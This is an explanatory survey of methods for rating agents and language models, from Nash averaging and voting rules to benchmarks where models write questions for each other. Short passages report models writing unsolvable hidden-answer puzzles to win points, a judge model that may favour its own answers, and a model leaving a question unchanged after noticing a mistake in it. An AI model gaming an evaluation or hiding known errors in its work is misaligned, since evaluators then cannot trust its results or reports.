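
In rock–paper–scissors, suppose the stronger move wins 99% of the time, which has a logit of 4.6, because a certain win would have an infinite logit. If one evaluator picked rock too often, the other could gain an advantage by picking paper, and the same is true of the other two moves, so the only safe weights are 1/3 each. Each program then faces the opponent it beats as often as the one it loses to, so every score is 0.

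After the second rock is added, the two rocks must still have a combined weight of 1/3, or the other evaluator could exploit the imbalance. Any split between them meets this requirement, and the most even split gives each rock 1/6. Paper meets a rock 1/3 of the time and scissors 1/3 of the time, so its score is 4.6/3 − 4.6/3 = 0. The other agents also score 0, so they are all still tied.

When ratings explain all the results, both evaluators pick the top-rated agent. Every other agent's score is its rating minus the top-rated agent's, so the order is the same as under Elo. Nash averaging can therefore change the ranking only when the table has a cyclic part.

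The method also works for agents and tasks, with one evaluator picking agents and the other picking the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games and found that the human player tied for first with several programs. They concluded that better-than-human performance on this benchmark came from a selection of games that suited the programs.

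That conclusion is perhaps too strong. All agents with a positive weight in the equilibrium have equal scores by definition. An agent could share first place by being the only one good at a few hard games, even if it is poor at most others.

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures performance. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces an agent's score on each Atari game with one of four grades, based on which quarter of the field the agent is in. It finds that an agent called Rainbow is the strongest, even when an adversary chooses the mix of games.

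### Deviation ratings for more than two players

Nash averaging needs two sides with exactly opposed interests. With three players, or with interests that partly agree, a game can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. For instance, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a car with its steering wheel on the left is better suited to driving on the right. Finding an equilibrium can also take far too long.

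*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser idea, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a set of choices, one per player, at random from a distribution that all the players know, so their choices can be coordinated. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. A choice's rating is the average gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative in equilibrium.

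Many distributions meet this condition. The algorithm finds one that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that it can't lower further, and repeats this for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. Several distributions may remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings.

Marris and colleagues prove that:

- adding a copy of an agent changes no ratings;
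- an agent that randomly imitates others gets the corresponding average of their ratings;
- an agent that does at least as well as another in every line-up never gets a lower rating;
- a bonus that depends only on what the other players choose has no effect;
- with two players and opposed interests, the ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant.

They tried the method on LiveBench, a language model benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. In their version, two players each pick a model, and a third picks a task and earns more the further apart the two models' scores are. Four models tied for first place, each with its own strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at writing code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at other tasks.

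Someone who has to buy one model may find a four-way tie unhelpful. A plain average would have produced a winner, but the result would have depended on how much summarising counts relative to coding, which the benchmark's designers set when they chose how many tasks of each kind to include.

### Replacing Elo with equilibrium ratings

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice between Elo and equilibrium ratings matters in practice, using 17 language models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which of two answers was better. In the paper's game, a "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, while a third player picks a prompt that separates the two models. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff for picking the same model as the king.

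With the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, and a few models moved by one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 added prompts, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500.

The second result holds largely by design, since Liu and colleagues built their ratings to ignore exact copies. An ordinary maximum-entropy rule failed in this three-player game, so they devised a measure of entropy that treats similar choices as one. The guarantee does not extend to prompts that are only nearly identical, although the rankings degraded gradually. The agreement on the original prompts is more informative, because it suggests that the rating method hardly mattered for these data until someone tampered with the prompts.

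Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the leading model. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may favour its own answers and that the rankings are not an objective assessment of the models.

They also simulated what happens when developers keep adding models that maximise their rating. Under Elo, the new models specialised in whichever skill the most prompts tested, because improving at that skill raised their rating fastest. Under equilibrium ratings, the models improved across different skills. The simulation represents each model as a short list of skill levels, so it illustrates an incentive but doesn't predict what companies will do.

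### Ranking by votes

Another approach treats each game, task or prompt as a voter that ranks the agents. An agent that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is the Condorcet winner. When the majority votes form a cycle, there may be no such winner, and voting methods differ in how they handle this case. The Kemeny–Young method picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences, but finding that ranking takes too long when there are many agents.

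Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate this ranking with a rating θ for each agent. Every preference for a over b adds an error of

1 / (1 + exp((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the error changes. The error is near 0 if a's rating is well above b's and near 1 if it is well below. A program then adjusts the ratings in small steps to reduce the total. This is the method that did better than Elo on Atari data in the 2026 comparison by Lanctot and colleagues.

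Five votes are enough to show that the Condorcet winner can differ from the agent Elo ranks first. Two voters rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. A majority of three to two prefers C to each of the other agents, so C is the Condorcet winner. Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Neither answer is wrong, because the two methods use different criteria.

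If there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings with the lowest total error put it first, but the program may stop before it finds those ratings. On real elections and other rankings with up to 500 candidates, the program put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases in every size group. With more than 500 candidates, it did so in only 56% of cases.

Lanctot and colleagues also used the method to predict the results of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 human players. Each game has 21 pairs of players to rank. At its best, the method put an average of 8.10 pairs per game in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo. The practical gain was small, from about 60% of pairs correct to 61%.

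Researchers now combine voting with methods for handling cycles. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) compared search programs across more than 400 games and other environments. Within each game, they used α-Rank, which models a population that keeps switching to agents that beat the current one and rates each agent by its long-run share of the population. They then combined the results from different games with Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting method.

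Some voting rules ignore duplicate candidates, but Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring duplicate voters would go against the idea of voting. If the voters are prompts, adding many similar prompts can still skew the result. Voting also discards the size of a win, so 51% and 99% may count the same.

### A separate equilibrium for each context

Some cycles come from disagreement among the people judging the agents. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three language models, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of all users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each user's preferences are consistent, and the cycle disappears when we look at each group separately.

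*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a language or a user group. The agents with a positive weight are the winners in that context. This suits a service that chooses a model for each incoming question. Users have usually compared only a few of the models in any one context, so the method estimates the missing comparisons and applies a correction that reduces the effect of errors in those estimates.

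### Objections to equilibrium ratings

Equilibrium ratings can ignore most of the pool. If one agent usually beats each of the others, it gets all the weight, and only results against it count. Suppose X beats this champion 10% of the time and beats everyone else, while Y beats the champion 15% of the time and loses to everyone else. Nash averaging ranks Y above X. The ranking is also more sensitive to luck because it depends on a small share of the games. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a small subset of prompts heavily influenced their model ratings.

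The ratings can also change abruptly. In the invented example with win rates of 80%, 80% and 55%, the equilibrium gives A and C about 47% of the weight each and B about 7%, and all three agents score 0. If C's win rate against A falls from 55% to 45%, a difference that luck could easily produce over 100 games, A beats both of the others and takes all the weight. B's score then falls from 0 to −1.4, although none of B's results have changed.

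Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps and prove a weaker kind of stability. If no logit in the table is off by more than some amount, an evaluator who uses the equilibrium weights can't lose by more than that amount on average. The old weights would therefore still be fairly safe after the change, even though the published scores would be very different.

Ma and colleagues prevent the jumps by penalising weights that are concentrated on a few agents. The equilibrium is then always unique, and its weights can change only in proportion to changes in the data. But a common penalty of this kind, based on the squares of the weights, loses some protection against clones. Suppose wins are worth 1, losses are worth −1 and the penalty is a quarter of the sum of the squared weights. With one rock, rock, paper and scissors each get a third of the weight. With two identical rocks, the rocks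 together get 34%, paper 36% and scissors 30%.

A more basic objection is that an equilibrium rating doesn't measure how often an agent wins. In a club where 80% of the members always play rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, paper scores 85% on average, rock 50% and scissors 15%, yet Nash averaging rates them equally. The plain average is more useful to someone about to play in that club, because the many rock players are real opponents rather than accidental duplicates. Equilibrium ratings make more sense when opponents can choose their agent in response, or when anyone can add entries to the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that Nash averaging takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

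Weighting cannot make up for an agent missing from the table. If nobody has entered scissors, both evaluators rank paper first with a score of 0 and give rock −4.6. Adding a hundred more rocks would not change either score, but adding one scissors would bring back the three-way tie.

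## Which other agents should a test contain?

No weighting can make up for an agent missing from a test, so an evaluator has to choose the agents before deciding how to rank them.

### A score as a weighted sum

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, who define social intelligence as a weighted sum of results over line-ups, also give weights to the environments and to the places in them. The full formula is:

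Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) Σ_i w_S(i, μ) Σ_l w_L(l) R_i(μ, l, π)

- π is the agent under test, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, from a set M. Its weight is w_M(μ).
- i is a place in that environment, such as White or Black in chess, with weight w_S(i, μ).
- l is a list of agents from a population Π who fill the other places, with weight w_L(l).
- R_i(μ, l, π) is the average reward that π can expect in place i with those agents around it.

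Each Σ adds up everything to its right. If each set of weights sums to 1, the score is a weighted average.

The weights determine what the score measures. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the test contains only this game, played for many rounds, and the population has two kinds of agent. Some always cooperate. Others play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

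An agent that always defects averages 5 per round against the unconditional cooperators but only about 1 against tit-for-tat. An agent that plays tit-for-tat averages 3 against both. If the unconditional cooperators have 80% of the weight, the defector scores 4.2, which is above the tit-for-tat agent's 3, but if they have 20%, it scores only 1.8. Changing only the weights therefore changes whether the test rewards taking advantage of others or keeping up cooperation.

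Choosing a weight for every possible line-up would be a huge job, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest giving each agent one weight and multiplying the weights of the agents in a line-up. If an expert has a weight of 0.1, a four-player game in which that expert fills all three other places has a weight of 0.001. This rule makes all-expert line-ups very rare, and it can't give extra weight to partners who have practised together.

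The full sum usually has too many terms to compute, so a real test samples some of them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep the chance of sampling a case separate from its weight, because a case with little weight may still be informative. But their test formula multiplies each sampled result by its weight, and they also allow sampling in proportion to the weights, which would count the weights twice. With repeated sampling, two line-ups with weights of 80% and 20% would then count for about 94% and 6%. Dividing each weight by the chance of sampling that case would correct this.

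### What makes a good test

A test with two agents is not social if neither can affect what the other does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes. An evaluator could make this test look competitive by rewarding each agent with the difference between their results, or cooperative by using the average instead.

One proposal is to measure interaction directly. The evaluator tests the same agent with two different groups of other agents and compares its actions, then repeats this for many pairs of groups. The average difference is the action dependency. Doing the same with rewards gives the reward dependency. A test needs both measures because an agent's actions and rewards can each change without the other.

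*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) adds several more general requirements. The most important is validity, which means that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can fail by being too broad, if success depends on abilities that have nothing to do with other agents. It can also be too narrow. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would excel in a test made up only of chess but be useless at anything else. A small population has the same weakness, because an agent can specialise in beating its few members. The paper recommends a mixture of random agents, fixed policies, learning programs and people, with both low and high social intelligence.

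Reliability is how close the test result comes to the true value of Υ. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Bias suggests that the sampling favours the wrong cases or that the episodes are the wrong length. High variance suggests that the episodes are too few or too short.

They define efficiency as reliability divided by the time the test takes, where reliability is e^(−error). This formula favours very short tests, even useless ones. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so a test that took one step and always reported 0 would have a squared error of at most 1, and therefore a reliability and an efficiency of at least 0.37. A perfect test of 1,000 steps would have an efficiency of only 0.001. The ratio makes more sense for comparing tests that reach the same reliability. Opponents who are far too strong or far too weak do waste time, because the agent's actions then hardly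 affect its rewards.

Boundedness keeps the sum finite. It requires rewards to stay between fixed limits, such as −1 and 1, and the weights to have a fixed total.

Team symmetry means that an agent's result does not depend on which position it occupies, as long as it keeps the same teammates. In a game of two against two, the evaluator may swap the teams or swap two partners, but exchanging players between the teams creates a different contest. The definition also requires teams of equal size, so a game with three hunters chasing one prey is not team-symmetric. When a game is not symmetric, the test has to try the agent in every position that could affect its result.

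Finally, a test should give different results to agents of different ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo warn that a game with an easy equilibrium may therefore be a poor choice.

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

*Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016) uses such properties to compare the strengths and weaknesses of five environments, including the games matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma.

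In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the evader wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the rounds on average against anybody, so even a brilliant predictor would do no better against that player than someone flipping a coin. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues) therefore calls the game useless for testing agents that have a true source of randomness.

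The game is more informative when deterministic programs play each other, because each can look for patterns in the other's choices. But the results still don't guarantee a consistent ranking of the programs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with three simple programs that take turns in both roles. The second beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third draw.

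The prisoner's dilemma has no such safe random policy, and the two places are symmetric. It is less clear whether the game tests competition or cooperation. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo classify games by the correlation between the rewards in two places across line-ups. The correlation is 1 for teammates, who always share the same reward, and −1 for opponents in a two-sided zero-sum game.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this measure gives different values for different agents. Suppose the other player either always cooperates or always defects. An agent that always defects gets 5 per round against the cooperator, who gets 0, while it and the defector each get 1, so the correlation between the two players' rewards is −1. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, both players average 3 with the cooperator and about 1 with the defector, so the correlation is 1. The same game with the same opponents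 therefore looks purely competitive for the first agent and purely cooperative for the second. An evaluator would have to average over the agents under test, so the classification would also depend on them.

### Breeding opponents by selection

Choosing a good range of opponents for a test is circular, because it requires measuring them first. There are three main proposals for avoiding this problem.

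The Darwin–Wallace distribution, which Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and others proposed in 2011, starts with very simple agents and lets selection produce better ones. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw an environment at random, giving each one a probability of 2^(−K). K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
2. Draw several agents in the same way. Each extra bit halves an agent's probability, so simple agents dominate this first generation.
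3. Let the agents act in the environment for a number of steps and record their rewards.
4. With some fixed probability, replace the environment with a new one. Remove each agent with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and replace it with a draw from the previous generation's distribution.
5. Treat the resulting mix of agents as the next generation and repeat from step 3.

Agents that do well among their contemporaries become more common, so tests containing later generations should be harder. An evaluator could then report how well an agent does among agents from generation 10 or generation 1,000 without first measuring those agents.

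Nobody can carry out the procedure exactly, because no program can calculate K for every possible agent. The value of K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. The procedure may be extremely slow to start. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the chance of drawing an agent with even a little intelligence "discouragingly remote".

Selection also does not guarantee that a later generation is better in every respect. In a population playing rock–paper–scissors, a surplus of rock favours paper, a surplus of paper favours scissors, and a surplus of scissors favours rock again. Later generations would keep returning to earlier strategies instead of improving on them.

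The test would be easier to run if it replaced the random programs with existing AI systems, selected by their results in earlier tests. But the scale would then depend on which systems people happened to have built. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues see their experiments as a step towards such a test.

### Counting the opponent as part of the task

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) treats the program of a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, as part of the game, so the opponent needs no separate rating. The game's complexity K is the length of its description, including the opponent's code, plus the logarithm of the expected running time of one episode. This sum is much like Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty. K is computable because it uses the description as written, which need not be the shortest possible.

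Schaul and colleagues build on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which defines an agent's intelligence as its total reward over all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. A stronger opponent is supposed to make a game more complex, which lowers the game's weight.

However, a long program need not be a strong player. Even unused code would make an opponent count as more complex. Training can take a neural network from random play to master level without changing its length or running time. In noughts and crosses, a few lines of code can play perfectly by searching every continuation, and the running time of the search adds only about 19 bits to the program's complexity. A program that stored an arbitrary move for each position would need thousands of bits and play badly.

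Schaul and colleagues assume that games with short descriptions are usually simple, though they acknowledge exceptions such as Go. This may hold for the rules of games, but it seems much less likely to hold for opponents, because programmers can make a player stronger by letting the same code search for longer. The formula adds only one bit each time the running time doubles.

The choice of language matters too. Schaul and colleagues report that defining noughts and crosses takes two pages in one game description language and six lines in another. For Kolmogorov complexity, changing the reference machine shifts lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Hibbard's *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) shows that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless the reference machine is restricted in some way.

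Researchers also disagree about giving hard games less weight. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that people do not judge human intelligence this way. Schaul and colleagues reply that complex games greatly outnumber simple ones, so together they still have substantial weight. They add that games every agent can win do not affect the ranking.

The reply works for moderately complex games. But the weights have a finite total, so beyond some program length all the remaining games together have almost no weight, however many there are. If the best opponents have very long programs, beating them will hardly change an agent's score. Their weight would be so small that a random sample of games would almost never include them.

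### Ranking by the opponents an agent can predict

Hibbard's own measure, which uses no weights, is based on matching pennies with deterministic programs. A predictor "learns" an evader if it guesses all of the evader's choices correctly after some finite number of rounds. Hibbard groups evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use, and each level includes all evaders from the levels below. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

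The proof that some predictor can master each level is easiest to follow when the evaders are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. The predictor starts with a list of every evader that has at most m states. In each round it makes the choice that the first machine on the list would make, then deletes every machine that would have chosen differently from the actual evader. The actual evader stays on the list, and each mistake removes at least one machine ahead of it, so the mistakes must eventually stop.

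This method quickly becomes impractical. If we count relabelled copies separately, there are m × (2m)^(2m) such machines with exactly m states, so there are 512 with two states and about 10^27 with ten.

No predictor can master every level, because an evader with enough computing power can run a copy of the predictor's program and always choose the opposite of what it predicts. Every predictor with limited resources therefore has a finite score. Hibbard also records how many rounds a predictor needs before it stops making mistakes, which separates fast learners from slow ones at the same level.

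Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, prove that no program can calculate the scores in the version based on computing time. They start with a very poor predictor that always chooses 1 and another that scores higher. For any program P, they then define a third predictor that chooses 1 until P has had time to finish, and afterwards copies the higher-scoring predictor. The third predictor scores higher than the poor one only if P eventually stops. A general method for comparing two predictors would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no method can do.

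The finite-state version avoids this problem if the predictor is finite too. Two finite machines playing each other must eventually return to an earlier combination of states and repeat themselves. An evaluator can therefore find out who wins by running the match long enough, but the number of evaders is an obstacle.

The levels are somewhat arbitrary. Hibbard takes them from a particular list of functions that limit the evader's computing time. Alexander and Hibbard show that other ways of comparing growth rates give different scales. On one of these scales, a predictor has level O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time in round n is at most some constant times n². These levels overlap, so they produce nested categories instead of a single number.

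They also prove that ordinary numbers cannot describe all rates of growth. Suppose faster growth always got a higher number, with no upper limit. We could then pick functions with numbers above 1, above 2, and so on, and construct one function that eventually outgrows them all. Its number would have to be higher than every whole number, which is impossible.

Long but weak opponents are less of a problem here than in the formula of Schaul and colleagues. An evader that computes for an hour and then always chooses 0 may belong to a high level, but that level also contains much harder evaders, and the predictor has to learn all of them.

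Under this strict rule, one failure can ruin a score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine changing an excellent predictor so that it deliberately loses to one specific evader in the lowest class. It would still play almost as well as before, but it would fall to the bottom of the hierarchy. They note that people could end up there for similar reasons. They conclude that average results are more meaningful, but averaging over infinitely many opponents requires the evaluator to choose a set of weights, a choice the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

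In some games, evaluators can rely less on the choice of opponents by judging an agent's moves as well as its results. Ismail (2022) does this for chess in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, where a player's score falls with each mistake that a reference program finds. The reference program must be stronger than the player. Otherwise the player could raise the score by deliberately choosing a worse move that the program rates higher.

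### Six agents in nine cells

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues studied the effect of adding other agents to a test designed for one. Their 2012 experiments used 100 randomly generated environments, each with nine connected cells. Two special characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, and the rewards halved with each step. Each agent collected the reward in its cell, and agents in the same cell shared it equally.

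The six agents included an "oracle" that had access to Good's next move, a simple follower that moved to Good's cell whenever that cell was adjacent, and an agent that moved at random. The other three were the standard learning programs Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which start without prior information and estimate from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation.

When each agent was alone, the follower averaged a reward of just over 0.5 per step and the random agent averaged 0. The learners improved slowly and got closer to the follower's average after 10,000 steps. When all six competed in the same environment, the learners did no better than the random agent. The random agent's average fell slightly below 0 because the others took most of the positive rewards.

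The learners scored poorly even without strong rivals. When Insa-Cabrera and colleagues removed the oracle and the follower, the learners' averages stayed below 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Rewards had been available even with the oracle present, since the follower earned a good share while competing with it.

Their explanation is the size of the learners' tables. These programs keep a separate entry for every situation they observe and treat any two situations as unrelated, even if the only difference is the position of an irrelevant agent. The number of possible situations therefore multiplies with each new agent. Counting only who is in which cell, and excluding cases where Good and Evil share a cell, gives these upper limits:

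| Agents present | Possible situations | Steps | Learners' average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 648 | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's |
| All six, competing | 38 million | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | 472,392 | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 52,488 | 100,000 | Close to 0.2 for two of them, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

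A learner on its own could meet each situation about 15 times. With two other learners and the random agent present, it could have met at most about 2% of the situations. In the last experiment, it had time to meet each situation roughly twice, and the results improved. An equal share of a perfect total would have been 0.33.

The last experiment both removed the random agent and allowed ten times as many steps, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The learners also kept changing their behaviour, which made one another's estimates out of date, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of the tables' size. Still, the failure without any strong rivals is good evidence that much of the difficulty did not come from the rivals' skill.

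When the agents had to cooperate, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave each one the group's average reward, so an agent could receive a good reward after a bad move because another agent had done well. With the random agent present, the three learners did even worse than in competition. Without it, and with many more steps, they did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA improved the most.

In a final experiment, two Q-learning agents competed against two SARSA agents, and teammates shared rewards. The two teams did about equally well, but within a team, one agent typically earned about 0.13 and the other almost nothing.

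Insa-Cabrera and colleagues see the results as encouraging for the Darwin–Wallace distribution, because even very simple agents made the test much harder after a single generation. They also suggest that an evaluator might be able to measure social intelligence using opponents that have less of it than the agent under test. The results support this suggestion less well, because a random agent cannot bargain, deceive or respond to anybody. A learner that fails in its presence has not necessarily failed at anything social.

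In earlier tests without other agents, people scored about the same as fairly simple programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guess that people would do much better than the learning programs if the tests included other agents, even simple ones. If so, part of people's advantage would probably come from ignoring irrelevant movement. An evaluator could check this by replacing the other agents with objects that move at random.

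## Can agents measure each other by writing the test questions?

In a newer kind of test, AI models act as opponents by writing questions for each other, rather than by making moves in a game that somebody else designed, as opponents usually do. Stronger opponents write harder questions, so the test can get harder as new models join.

The motive for having agents write the questions is that fixed questions stop showing which model is better once every good model can answer them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the useful information then comes from a shrinking number of very hard questions, which only a few expensive experts can write. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiring more experts would not be enough for systems above human level, because the experts may not know which tasks are both hard and possible to check.

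This is probably too pessimistic about people as examiners. Hernández-Orallo points out that we can all think of questions whose answers we can check but not find. It is harder to choose the right difficulty. A useful question is one that only some models can answer. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that guessing a number between one and a million is useless as a test because every model will fail.

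### MathDuels

In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, hold a similar contest between 19 language models, counting high and low reasoning effort as separate models:

1. Each model writes 30 problems across six areas of mathematics. It first writes its own instructions, then a problem, and then a harder version of that problem.
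2. Every other model tries to solve each problem.
3. If any solver disagrees with the author's answer, GPT-5.4 checks that the problem has exactly one solution and picks the correct answer from those given.
4. A Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, estimates the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties.
5. An author's rating is the mean difficulty of its problems. The overall rating is the average of a model's solver and author ratings.

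When an author answers their own problem incorrectly, it counts for no more than the mean difficulty of the problems they got right. Without this cap, authors could raise their ratings by writing hard problems and getting the answers wrong. Suppose an author answers problems rated 1200, 1400 and 1600 correctly and one rated 2000 incorrectly. The last problem counts as 1400, so the author's rating is 1400 instead of 1550. The cap removes the gain without adding a penalty, since the author would also have been rated 1400 without the fourth problem.

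The check removed 11 of the 570 problems, which left 10,062 attempts. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a rating of 2268 against 2214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the best author, 1624 to 1473, and this put it first overall. However, the confidence intervals of the two models' overall ratings overlap.

For 39% of the valid problems, every solver found the answer. Like undefeated players, these problems get finite ratings only if the fit includes an extra assumption. The evaluators choose how strong that assumption is, and their choice affects every author's mean.

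The evaluators' instructions also affect the results. Solvers made errors on 5.1% of attempts when four strong authors wrote problems in a single step, and on 25.0% when they used the full three-step procedure. An author's rating therefore partly measures how well the model responds to this procedure.

Xu and colleagues also report that the test gets harder as stronger models join. They found that 27.6% of problems by the two newest models went unsolved by at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of problems by the other models. An increase in difficulty is plausible, but they report 275 problems by the two newest models, which doesn't fit a design with 30 problems per model.

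GPT-5.4 decides disputes in a contest it also competes in. In 97.5% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with it on which problems to exclude, but Gemini is also a contestant.

### The Token Games

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using puzzles that a computer can check. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. For example, a function might test whether x² equals 1,522,756, in which case 1234 is a solution.

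The author must submit a solution along with the puzzle. If the author's solution fails, the solver gets the point. If it works and the solver finds no solution, the author gets the point. If both succeed, the round is a draw. The models take turns as author for 14 rounds, and the one with more points wins the duel.

In 918 duels between 18 models, the model that wrote the puzzle won only about 16% of rounds. Its opponent solved the puzzle in 55.6% of rounds, and in another 28.2% the writer's own solution was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received but won 1.8% of the rounds in which it wrote the puzzle. The tournament cost about $2,400, while prizes for the people who wrote questions for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000.

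### Are good solvers also good authors?

Testing how well agents solve problems does not fully show how well they write them. In the published *MathDuels* ratings, the rank correlation between the two skills is about 0.6. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 as a solver and last as an author, while the low-effort version of Gemini 3 Flash ranked last as a solver and eighth as an author.

In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement when ten models questioned each other over 3,600 rounds on subjects from logic to the humanities. Three outside models had to approve each question before the opponent saw it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its questions correctly but came last as a questioner, because the outside models rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. For some of the questions rejected across the tournament, the model that wrote the question had noticed a mistake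 while checking its work but left the question unchanged.

| Test | Models | Who settles the answers | Rank correlation between solving and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MathDuels* | 19 | A contestant, in disputed cases | About 0.6 |
| *LivingArena* | 10 | Three outside models | 0.76 |
| *The Token Games* | 18 | A computer running the puzzle | 0.81 |

The pools and scoring rules differ, so the gaps between these correlations may not mean much. In all three tests, though, the skills overlap but are not the same. Checking one's own work seems to be a large part of the difference.

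Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's wrong answers to an opponent's questions were flukes. In subjects where one questioner had already exposed a weakness, the model failed a different questioner's questions 18.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it had shown no weakness. The wrong answers evidently reflected lasting gaps in what the models could do.

### Questions with a hidden answer

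An author can also win without being clever, by asking about something only it knows, such as "What number am I thinking of?" Making the author commit to an answer in advance does not help, because the solver still has no way to work it out.

Running the puzzle as code does not remove the problem either. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The answer is easy to check, but finding it may be beyond any solver, even one much more capable than the author.

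In *The Token Games*, the models that wrote the strongest puzzles did favour this general kind. Hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse, appeared in 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and cryptography in 50.7% of GPT-5.5's. To check whether puzzles depended on hidden information, Henniger and Poesia asked the models to solve their own puzzles again without their private notes. Of the valid puzzles, 95.0% were solved by the opponent, by the model that wrote them working without its notes, or by both.

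The paper attributes the remaining 5% to genuine difficulty, since these puzzles came mostly from the strongest authors. But those authors also wrote more cryptographic puzzles than the others did. Opponents solved most puzzles, so that 5% makes up roughly a fifth of the puzzles that won their author a point.

### Rewarding disagreement

Han and colleagues try to make hidden-answer questions worthless. In their method, SepaRank, several solvers receive the same question, and the question's author earns more when the solvers disagree more. Han and colleagues call this general approach adversarial psychometrics.

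The author writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each solver then states a probability p that the committed answer is yes. The scores are:

- solver's loss = (p − y)²
- author's reward = 4 × the variance of the solvers' probabilities

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a newsletter summary of the paper, includes a factor of four, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

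Suppose five solvers answer 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.63 and the variance is about 0.10, so the author earns 0.40. If the committed answer is yes, the solvers' losses are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.64. The last two would have done better to answer 0.5, which always gives a loss of 0.25.

The loss formula, known as the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. A solver that is 70% sure of "yes" has an expected loss of 0.21 if it answers 0.7, 0.25 if it answers 0.5 and 0.30 if it answers 1.

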